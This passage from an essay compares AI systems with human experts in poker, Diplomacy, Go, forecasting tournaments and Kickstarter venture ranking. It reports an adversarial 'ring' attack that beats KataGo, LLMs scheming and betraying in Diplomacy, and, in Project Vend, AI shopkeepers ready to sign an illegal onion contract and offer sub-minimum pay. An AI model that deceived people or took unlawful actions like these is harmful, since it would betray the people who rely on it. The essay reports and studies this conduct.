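| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −13.2 |
| GPT-5.3 alone | −16.0 |
| Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion | −19.4 |
| A player who always folds | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 alone | −136.2 |

GPT-4 would have lost less by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 followed less than three years later, so progress has been fast. But no people played in either study, and strong professionals win their usual 5 big blinds against other opponents, so the results don't show whether the best LLMs play better or worse than a professional.

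Some of the models' mistakes were elementary. GPT-5.3 misread about 2 per cent of its hands, for example by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. GPT-5.3 was also predictable. When an opponent opened the betting, it reraised only with its best cards, so an observant player could fold in response. The scores probably understate this weakness, since GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents.

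Li and colleagues think LLMs know the principles of poker but often apply the wrong one. Their system describes the situation with fixed labels, looks up advice written by human experts, and lets the LLM choose among a few sensible moves. The advice covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. The system cut the losses of three models by 49 to 61 per cent, though the advice was not a strong strategy on its own. The result supports Volz and Gigerenzer's view that intelligence lies in knowing which heuristic fits which situation, and suggests that LLMs had too little of this knowledge in poker. But the experts only had to write it down once and did not have to be present during play.

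LLMs can also play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) found that the models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 were the strongest. The models also gave illegal orders 6 to 14 per cent of the time. Some of their weakness came from timid play rather than a lack of ability. When the researchers told one small model to attack more, it won 9 games out of 10 instead of 3. Its opponents were other small models, and a person might have punished the same aggression.

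Most other tests also set models against each other. Vals AI ran 20,000 hands of ten-seat poker among 17 models, and GPT-5.2 came first. In February, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google DeepMind's platform was adding poker and Werewolf, a party game in which a few players lie about who they are and the rest try to expose them. Google's Gemini 3 models led the early rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. *MindGames* (2026) describes a similar arena for testing how well models reason about one another's beliefs. Such rankings show which models lie or detect lies best against other models, but a person could still find the top model easy to fool.

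### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Go has no hidden information or negotiation, and programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacking program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned only from games against KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

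In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring and then surrounds it. KataGo does not treat the ring as endangered until it is too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Yet ordinary amateurs beat the attacker.

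The attack also works on other superhuman Go programs, and people can copy it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned it from the attacker's games and used it to beat KataGo without computer help.

KataGo learned by playing itself, so if it never attacks rings this way, it gets little practice defending them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this. One defence was extra training on ring positions, which KataGo's developer had already begun. Another was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. Both defences stopped most of the attacks KataGo had already faced, so the researchers trained new attacks.

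| KataGo's defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (original attack) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra training, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped, but a program far stronger than any person still lost about half its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. The attack that won 81 per cent of its games needed less than 5 per cent of the defended program's computing. A third defence, which used a different type of neural network, had the same weakness. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. People find all of them about equally easy to handle, and a novice can learn how from a short explanation.

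This is a real example of a weaker player being able to improve a stronger one's play. Someone who would lose every normal game to KataGo could watch it play, notice a ring of stones in danger and override the next move, with a very good chance of being right. But that person would have to know what to look for, and it was an algorithm that found the weakness.

### Are these games stable?

A defender of the stable-world principle can say that all these games are stable because their rules never change. Poker players know the chance of each deal, and although they don't know an opponent's strategy, they know every move it could produce. By the definitions used so far, poker combines risk with ambiguity and involves no radical uncertainty. Sokota and colleagues set a similar limit on their own methods, which they expect to work on problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

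Critics can answer that the supposed obstacle was unpredictable people rather than the rules, since Gigerenzer based his case against fully self-driving cars partly on unpredictable human drivers. Professional poker players also try to be unpredictable, so if unpredictable people were enough to defeat algorithms, Libratus and Ataraxos should have lost.

The critics are right that a player using an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to predict what opponents will do, provided that the possible moves are known. Defenders can keep the principle by basing stability on the rules alone, but then they can't call a situation unstable just because it involves people. They would have to show that the people in it can do things nobody has listed.

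Go poses the opposite problem for the defenders, because its rules are fixed and KataGo still blundered in positions unlike those it had practised. Brown and Sandholm note that people also learned to beat the programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. Stability would be better defined by whether new situations resemble the ones a system learned from. Under that definition, an opponent can make a game unstable without changing the rules, by steering it into positions the system finds unfamiliar. This version of the principle fits the evidence better, and it gives people a role whenever they can recognise such positions.

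Open settings lack features of these games that the programs' methods rely on. Suppose two companies are negotiating a merger. One might bring in a rival bidder, leak the terms to a newspaper or ask the government to block the deal, and both might gain from an agreement that neither has thought of. Self-play can't prepare a program for moves that its simulator leaves out, and the companies can't replay the merger a million times to see which strategy works. A game whose rules the player has to discover is closer to such a negotiation than poker is.

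The victories of Libratus and Ataraxos are therefore weak evidence that AI would negotiate the merger well. But they don't suggest that a person would do better, and a poker champion's skill also comes from long practice under fixed rules. LLMs are more plausible negotiators than either program because they need no simulator and can read the newspaper leak. Their poker and Diplomacy results give some reason to doubt that they would do well, but those tests measured them mostly against machines.

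## Forecasting tournaments between people and AI

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this made Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock began asking people for the probabilities of future events and scoring their answers against what happened. In later tournaments, he and his colleagues called the people with the best records "superforecasters".

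These tournaments are a harder test for AI than poker or Go, because no simulator reproduces the wars, elections and prices the questions cover. They also apply Knight's idea of grouping one person's many unusual judgments.

### How Metaculus compares people with bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs regular contests for bots that use LLMs to research a question and produce a forecast. It gives some of the same questions to ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots competed on 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them.

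Of these 99 questions, 63 had a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the American government would class the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May, which it did. Another 27 had a numerical answer, such as the average price of petrol in April, and 9 were multiple choice.

The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid their forecasts and discussions from the bots, which forecast only in the last hour and a half. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not get into the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities, which limits the effect of any one extreme forecast.

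If the event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots give an event a probability of 0.8 and the professionals give it 0.9. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) = −11.8. If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to it not happening, and the bots score 100 × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = +69.3. If events like this happen 90 per cent of the time, the bots lose an average of 3.7 points per question. If they happen 80 per cent of the time, the bots gain 4.4. The team whose probabilities are closer to the truth wins in the long run, but one surprise can matter a lot. If one such question out of 99 resolved the other way, the bots' average score would change by 0.8 points.

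Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score in each season.

| Season | Bots' average score | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score −20 if they gave 57 per cent to something that happened and the professionals gave it 70 per cent. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 69.8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for spring 2026 runs from −4.9 to +2.4, which excludes a gap close to the old one, but either side could be slightly ahead. Two equally good teams would usually differ by more than the summer gap.

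Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. The professionals won clearly as individuals but only narrowly as a team. One likely reason is that they could read each other's forecasts, so each professional's forecast already contained much of what the group knew. The bots worked separately and had more to gain from being combined. But adding more bots did not always help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

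The bots improved partly because the models got better and partly because of the programs built around the models. As a baseline, Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which search the news, forecast five times with the same short prompt and combine the results. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of these came second among 96 bots. By spring 2026, the best came eighteenth, behind bots that split the research into several steps and combined several models. Seven of the ten leading bot makers were hobbyists.

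The simple bots' prompt includes the heuristic of giving extra weight to the status quo, because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This helps with most questions but is misleading just before a sudden change, when Gigerenzer expects people to have the advantage. If the professionals had been much better at spotting such changes, they should have kept a clear lead, since the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a confident forecast of no change when a change occurs. However, a season of about 100 questions may contain few sudden changes.

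De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so the professionals' scores may overstate how well they would do without it. The scores also don't show how well a professional would do by starting from the best bot's forecast and changing it only with good reason, the forecasting equivalent of an override.

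### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is less controlled. New and experienced forecasters answer new topical questions each week for prizes of $5,000 (Metaculus, 2026). On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and no AI had won the Cup before.

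De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares results like the Cup's to exhibition matches. Anyone can enter, entrants do not all answer the same questions, and whoever wins a single season against hundreds of competitors has usually been lucky as well as skilled. The Cup shows that bots can compete with strong human forecasters, but the Metaculus comparison of bots with professionals is better evidence of how close the two are.

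A year earlier, de Neufville had written that LLMs could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He still thinks LLMs' judgment is generally worse, because they lack the tacit knowledge people get from living. But he now thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he had supposed, since people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in the Ethiopian election board's documents, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. People could do this work too, but few would do all of it for a $5,000 contest.

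De Neufville's explanation differs from the one the stable-world principle would suggest. The world did not become more stable between 2025 and 2026. If de Neufville is right, much of what looked like human skill under uncertainty was a way of coping with limited time, and AI has more time than people do.

A tie could also mean that both sides have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian edition of an *Economist* article, suggests such a limit may exist. Two methods will look equally good if most of the remaining error is noise, as with predictions of reoffending. De Neufville thinks AI, at least, has room to improve, because its current faults are ordinary ones. The systems misapply probability, cannot open some web pages, and are sometimes overconfident.

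### ForecastBench's finding of parity

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters instead of Metaculus's professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it with two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions by filling in standard templates from series of figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from other forecasting platforms.

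In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, Cassi's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another LLM review their reasoning. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the Institute considers the better test because they often require judgment about new, one-off events.

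"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to show a real difference, but a test on a small sample can miss one. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

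The larger problem is that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so they and the 2026 systems answered different questions. Raw scores would be misleading because one set might be easier. ForecastBench deals with this on market questions by comparing each forecaster with the market. It uses the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, gives the superforecasters' average as 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have been settled, against 0.1003 for the market price. Their adjusted score is therefore

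0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

where lower is better. Cassi's system has −0.0220 on its own, later questions.

This comparison is fair only if the market is about as hard to beat in 2026 as it was in 2024. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, writes that prediction markets have recently grown from an obscure hobby into an industry worth billions. If that growth has made prices more accurate, Cassi's lead over the market is more impressive than the superforecasters' lead was, but if it has mainly brought in gamblers, Cassi's lead may be less impressive.

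A week after the Institute's announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the Institute had compared AI systems that keep improving with a snapshot of people from two years earlier. Those people had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. In Tetlock's tournaments, teams consistently outperformed individuals.

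These objections are sound, but they mostly don't apply to the Metaculus comparison. Its professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same week, and they could discuss them. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and pointed out that the professionals had led by a large margin. That was true of the seasons up to mid-2025, the latest available when Good Judgment replied, but the two seasons published since show almost no margin. However, Metaculus's questions are short-term, as Good Judgment says, and a team that can revise its forecast for a year might still have an advantage that doesn't show up in a three-day window.

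The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. In mid-November, Alexander (2026) still relied on the July finding when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions.

Good Judgment also thinks many ForecastBench questions are too easy. Whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup counts as a market question, although forecasters can largely answer it from sports records. Dominus's figures also support the complaint, since about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent. The market has nearly settled those questions before anyone makes a forecast.

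### Copying the market

For each prediction-market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. A system can therefore do quite well by repeating that price. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

It is reasonable to start from the market price. The superforecasters saw it too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." But most of the money behind these prices has come from people, so an AI system that copies them gets credit for human judgment. The system has to improve on the price to show its own judgment.

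ForecastBench converts scores to an index on which perfect forecasts get 100 and always answering 50 per cent gets 50. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price shown.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A forecaster who copies the price | 70.9 |
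| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than someone who always answers 50 per cent when the prompt left out the market price. Given the price, they would have scored better by repeating it unchanged. These are plain LLMs without the search tools that the leading systems have, so their results provide little evidence about the best AI, but they show how much of an apparently respectable score can come from the price in the prompt.

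Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had enough settled questions. After allowing for some entries looking good by luck, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was demonstrably more accurate. This test is slightly harsh, because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price in the prompt. Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

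Cassi's system and the superforecasters performed best. Tested on their own, both beat even the fresher price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Testing them separately is reasonable because other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis. The copying problem therefore discredits most of the leaderboard but not the top of it. The best system and the best people seem to add similar amounts of information to the market.

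An AI system can also be useful without beating the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) evaluated one on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets and reports that it was slightly less accurate than the market, but that the two forecasts combined were more accurate than the market's alone.

Here is how that can happen, with invented numbers for two events that both occur.

| | First event | Second event | Average Brier score |
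|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.130 |
| AI system | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.185 |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.106 |

The AI system is less accurate than the market overall, but it errs on a different question, so the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either. Averaging in a system that only copied the market would not improve the forecasts. This is complementarity, though here the AI improves on a human crowd rather than a person improving on the AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for using superforecasters and AI together. That may well be the best policy, but as AI improves, people will be worth including only if they contribute knowledge it lacks.

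One way to show that AI can find a market's errors is to profit from them. A start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and Alexander believes him. But founders whose bots lost everything are less likely to mention it, so such stories are weaker evidence than a record that the organisers publish whatever the result.

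### Interest rates and Senate races

The *Financial Times* compared AI, markets and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It ran an AI system on decisions going back to November 2024 and tried to keep it from using information from after each forecast. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did about as well as the market. This may be because it drew on market forecasts. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

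Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes the newspaper's finding that superforecasters were 30 per cent more accurate than futures markets on average in 2024–2025, and its *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the newspaper as saying that they also beat the market in 2023. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s and the AI's forecast dropped below 90 per cent before catching up. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices shifted towards an end to the Fed's rate rises, but the superforecasters hardly changed their forecast, which proved correct.

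When the bank collapsed, the superforecasters ignored dramatic but misleading information, which is a skill Gigerenzer values. The bail judges who became stricter after hearing of one serious crime did the opposite. The evidence is thin, though, because the Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the AI's test covers little more than a dozen decisions. Good Judgment adds that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot avoid following a market's overreaction. A developer could fix this fault in the system's sources by leaving out market prices or giving them less weight.

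Human forecasters had a more recent success in a comparison that did not involve AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters' forecasts for 16 American races with those of the prediction market Polymarket on the day before the November election. The superforecasters had the better average Brier score, 0.086 against 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won there, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

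The superforecasters' lead depends heavily on a few results. In Iowa, they gave the Democrat a 52 per cent chance, while Polymarket gave him 43 per cent. He won, but if he had lost, their lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. They were also more confident than the market about the Democrats who won in Ohio and Michigan. Races on the same night tend to swing the same way, so these successes partly reflect a single correct judgment about the national mood. The comparison didn't include an AI system, so it can't show whether one would have made the same judgment.

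### What a scorable question leaves out

A defender of human judgment can object that none of these tournaments involves radical uncertainty, because the organisers have to define the possible outcomes and name a source that will settle the question before anyone can score a forecast. Nobody knew the probability that Anthropic would be classed as a supply chain risk, but the answer could only be yes or no, so the question was ambiguous, in the sense used earlier, rather than radically uncertain. AI could match people on every question of this kind and still be useless when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

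Tournament questions have a fixed set of possible answers, but the causes behind those answers can still be unlimited. Suppose someone had asked in September 2019 whether a disease unknown to medicine would kill a million people within two years. The answer could only be yes or no, and a forecaster could have given a probability without imagining the coronavirus. To do well on many such questions, a forecaster has to assign enough probability to causes nobody has thought of. Tournaments therefore test part of what people need under radical uncertainty.

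Forecasting tournaments test how well people and AI answer questions, not who thinks of the questions. Few people were worrying about a new coronavirus in September 2019, and an accurate forecaster cannot help a government that asks about something else. Metaculus's staff write the questions for its contests, and Good Judgment collects topics from decision-makers. Choosing what to ask looks like a promising use of human skill, though AI can contribute too, since Good Judgment already uses it to help generate questions.

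Decision-makers also need to know what would happen if they acted differently. Alexander distinguishes an ordinary forecast, such as whether the Democrats will win an election, from a conditional one, such as how likely a stock market crash is if they win. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, although they had no current measurement.

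Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal the effect of a decision. For example, a bad economy might cause the Democrats to win and then continue after the election. Crashes would then be more common after Democratic victories even if the party did nothing to cause them. To study this, the Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. This shows the change's true effect, but only inside a game with fixed rules.

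AI's progress has been a better test of forecasting in a changing world, and people and machines have both done badly at it. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in September. Events with a 5 per cent chance should happen sometimes, and some experts deny that there is a general problem, but luck is a poor explanation if the errors keep going in the same direction. In this case, the human forecasters showed no special ability to foresee a break with the past.

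The tournaments don't rule out a human advantage on questions that cannot be scored, but evidence for one is missing. The superforecasters' victories also came from questions with defined outcomes, so anyone who dismisses the tournaments for using such questions must also give up those victories as evidence of human skill under radical uncertainty. Beyond such questions, human ability is as unmeasured as AI's. Researchers can get somewhat closer by using unfamiliar cases that have a measurable result later, as in an experiment that ranked new ventures by how much money they would raise.

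Until there is better evidence, a long career of judgments that nobody scores is a weak reason to trust someone. The analysts who puzzled Tetlock had such careers and excellent reputations, but they contradicted each other about the Cold War, so many of them must have been wrong.

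## Picking new ventures on Kickstarter

An investor who backs a start-up is often judging a product that nobody has sold before, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was good. On Kickstarter, a website where inventors and small companies ask the public for money to make new products, the result is known within weeks. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde used Kickstarter in late 2025 to test whether LLMs or people are better at predicting which projects will raise the most money. Csaszar told his business school, Michigan Ross, that strategy had felt very different from computerised trading, because trading is about numbers and strategy "is all about words".

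### Thirty projects and 870 comparisons

The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money. All had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about the results. GPT-5 condensed each project's page into a summary of about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the amount raised so far and public comments. A forecaster might have to decide, for example, whether an app for giving money to vetted charities would raise more than a robot that cleans carpets.

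Each of 19 models made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order. The model's ranking ordered the projects by how many comparisons they won. A group of 346 managers recruited online together covered the same 870 comparisons, with each manager making three. Three investors ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries, on camera and without AI. They were MBA students or recent graduates who had worked in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. The researchers put all the predictions in a public archive before anyone knew the results.

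The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The last column below shows the money raised by the five projects each forecaster ranked highest, as a share of what the real top five raised.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
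| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

Like Gemini, most of the GPT-5 models did well, scoring between 0.67 and 0.71. Anthropic's Claude models finished near the bottom of the 19 models. Models that did well on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to rank the projects better, but scores on tests of general knowledge and programming had little relation to how well models ranked them.

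Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a correlation of 0.67, which is lower than Gemini's alone. The combination gave both rankings equal weight, so the investor's less accurate ranking lowered the result. A fund that averages its partners' opinions with a model's risks the same loss of accuracy. But the investor never saw Gemini's ranking, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person could have improved it by moving only a few ventures.

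### A lead over three investors

The gap between Gemini and the best investor falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.063). The evidence for a gap between Gemini and the managers is much stronger (p = 0.001).

Three investors are also too few to represent a profession. Their scores ranged from 0.45 to almost zero, so a fourth might have done much better or no better than chance. None of them was a veteran with a long record of successful investments. It also isn't obvious how to find the best person at this task, whereas everyone knew that Kasparov was the best at chess.

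The investors also had a harder format. They had to rank 30 summaries directly, while each model wrote a short analysis before each of its 870 choices. The researchers think that many small comparisons produce a more stable ranking than a single attempt to order everything. The managers used the easier format and still did badly, but each of them saw only six projects.

Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also overstates that model's ability. The researchers checked this with a second set of 26 projects, which only the models ranked. Gemini's correlation fell to 0.63, and GPT-5, on its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.69. Part of the drop is probably due to a harder task, because nearly a third of these projects raised less than $100, and projects that raise almost nothing are hard to rank. The models' ability therefore looks real, even if 0.74 slightly overstates it.

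The latest version of the paper seems to be a draft from February 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with experienced investors or founders.

### Two big winners and a simple rule

The managers' 85 per cent is weaker evidence for ordinary judgment than it looks, because two products account for most of it. Their top five projects raised far more than the best investor's, but a ring for controlling a computer raised $481,926 of that money and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684. Together, the two products brought in 78 per cent of the money raised by the real top five.

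Anyone with both products in their top five therefore scored at least 78 per cent, while anyone who left one out could have scored at most 67 per cent. The best investor, at 50 per cent, must have included only one of them. Picking both would matter a great deal to a venture fund, because a few big successes usually earn most of its profits. But as evidence of skill, it amounts to little more than two correct guesses. The managers did not do much better than chance at ranking most other pairs of products.

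The experiment had no simple rule among its contestants, but the list of projects makes one easy to try: a physical product will raise more than an app, a website or a piece of software. Of the 30 projects, 13 were physical products and 17 were not, which gives 13 × 17 = 221 pairs with one of each. The rule is right about 192 of them, or 87 per cent. It has nothing to offer on the other 214 pairs. With a coin toss for each of those, it would put about

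(192 + 107) / 435 = 69 per cent

of all pairs in the right order. That is slightly better than the best investor's 67 per cent, though well below Gemini's 79.

The rule also works on the second set of projects, where it is right on 140 of 168 mixed pairs, or 83 per cent. This second test matters because it is easy to find a good rule after seeing the results, as with the Michigan hospital rule. Although each product was new, the kind of product that attracts money on Kickstarter stayed much the same from one set to the next, so picking ventures there is less uncertain than it sounds.

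As with the bail rule, a very simple method does about as well as people. Its success also makes the models' results somewhat less impressive, because part of their accuracy requires only the information that gadgets outsell apps. The best models clearly used more than that, since they beat the rule by about ten percentage points.

### Theories that contradict the data

Csaszar and his colleagues set out to test critics who think the most important part of strategy happens before anyone ranks anything. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that entrepreneurs and scientists make progress by holding beliefs that the available evidence contradicts, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. A person with such a belief works out what would have to be true for it to succeed, then runs experiments to produce the missing evidence. They think AI can only fit its beliefs to what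 people already know, because it learns from past data.

Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that a machine carrying a person could never fly. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, agreed. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer of flight, died in a crash in 1896. In 1903, after another inventor's public failure, the *New York Times* guessed that success would take between one million and ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after that failure.

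Wilbur Wright described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers studied the same failures as everyone else but asked why each machine had failed. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. To solve lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested different wing shapes and found that Lilienthal's figures were too high. They also studied birds, but looked at how they tilt their wings in a turn instead of how much they weigh.

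This is a good account of how the Wrights worked, but it doesn't show that ignoring the evidence is wise. Lilienthal also believed in flight, and he died in a glider crash. An investor in 1900 who backed everyone with a passionate belief and no evidence would have lost a lot of money. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked an example in which the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell delusions beforehand from beliefs that are ahead of their time.

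The Wrights' behaviour also makes sense without unusual faith in flight. Suppose a series of wind-tunnel tests costs $1,000 and has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to an aeroplane worth $1 million. The tests are worth $10,000 on average, so someone who thinks they are 99 per cent likely to fail should still pay for them. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's readiness to act on it, and by that measure a cheap bet on a large prize can look like a strong belief.

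Their best reply would be that somebody has to think of the wind tunnel first. Nobody can calculate the value of an experiment that no one has thought of, which is the problem of radical uncertainty again. In 2024 they thought this put new discoveries beyond AI, and wrote that an LLM cannot solve new problems. They were wrong about that, since AI solved a Millennium Problem in September 2026. A narrower version of the claim still holds, because mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, whereas a theory about customers or wings has to be tested in the world. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a 2026 journal introduction, still lists causal reasoning among AI's significant limitations, while noting that AI is changing fast.

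The Kickstarter experiment barely tests this narrower claim, because the founders had already formed their theories and designed their products, and the models and the people only had to judge them. Csaszar and his colleagues accept this, and say their evidence favours AI for evaluating ventures but leaves open whether it can invent them.

The scoring weakens the test further. The winner on Kickstarter is the project that appeals to the most people with money to spend that month, which is nearly the opposite of a project based on a belief that everyone else thinks is mad. If the Wright brothers had asked the public for money in 1902, a forecaster might well have correctly predicted that they would raise very little, without learning anything about whether they would fly.

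### AI in charge of a shop

A better test would have AI invent a business, try things out and deal with the results. Simulations do part of this. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) gave 34 LLMs a business-school exercise in which a company must balance this year's profit against investment in new technology. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* reports that the models did better than people. But the exercise's designers fixed the payoffs in advance, as in a game.

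AI models have done worse at running real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The first version lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. After that trial, Anthropic concluded, "we would not hire Claudius".

A second version, with newer models and better tools, had largely stopped making weekly losses by December 2025. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the model check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Adding a second AI as chief executive, to stop the shopkeeper from being too generous, helped much less. It approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

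People still had to step in when the shop faced situations that nobody had planned for. An engineer offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both AIs were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. These interventions resemble broken-leg cases, but an LLM could have looked up both laws, so the problem was that it did not check.

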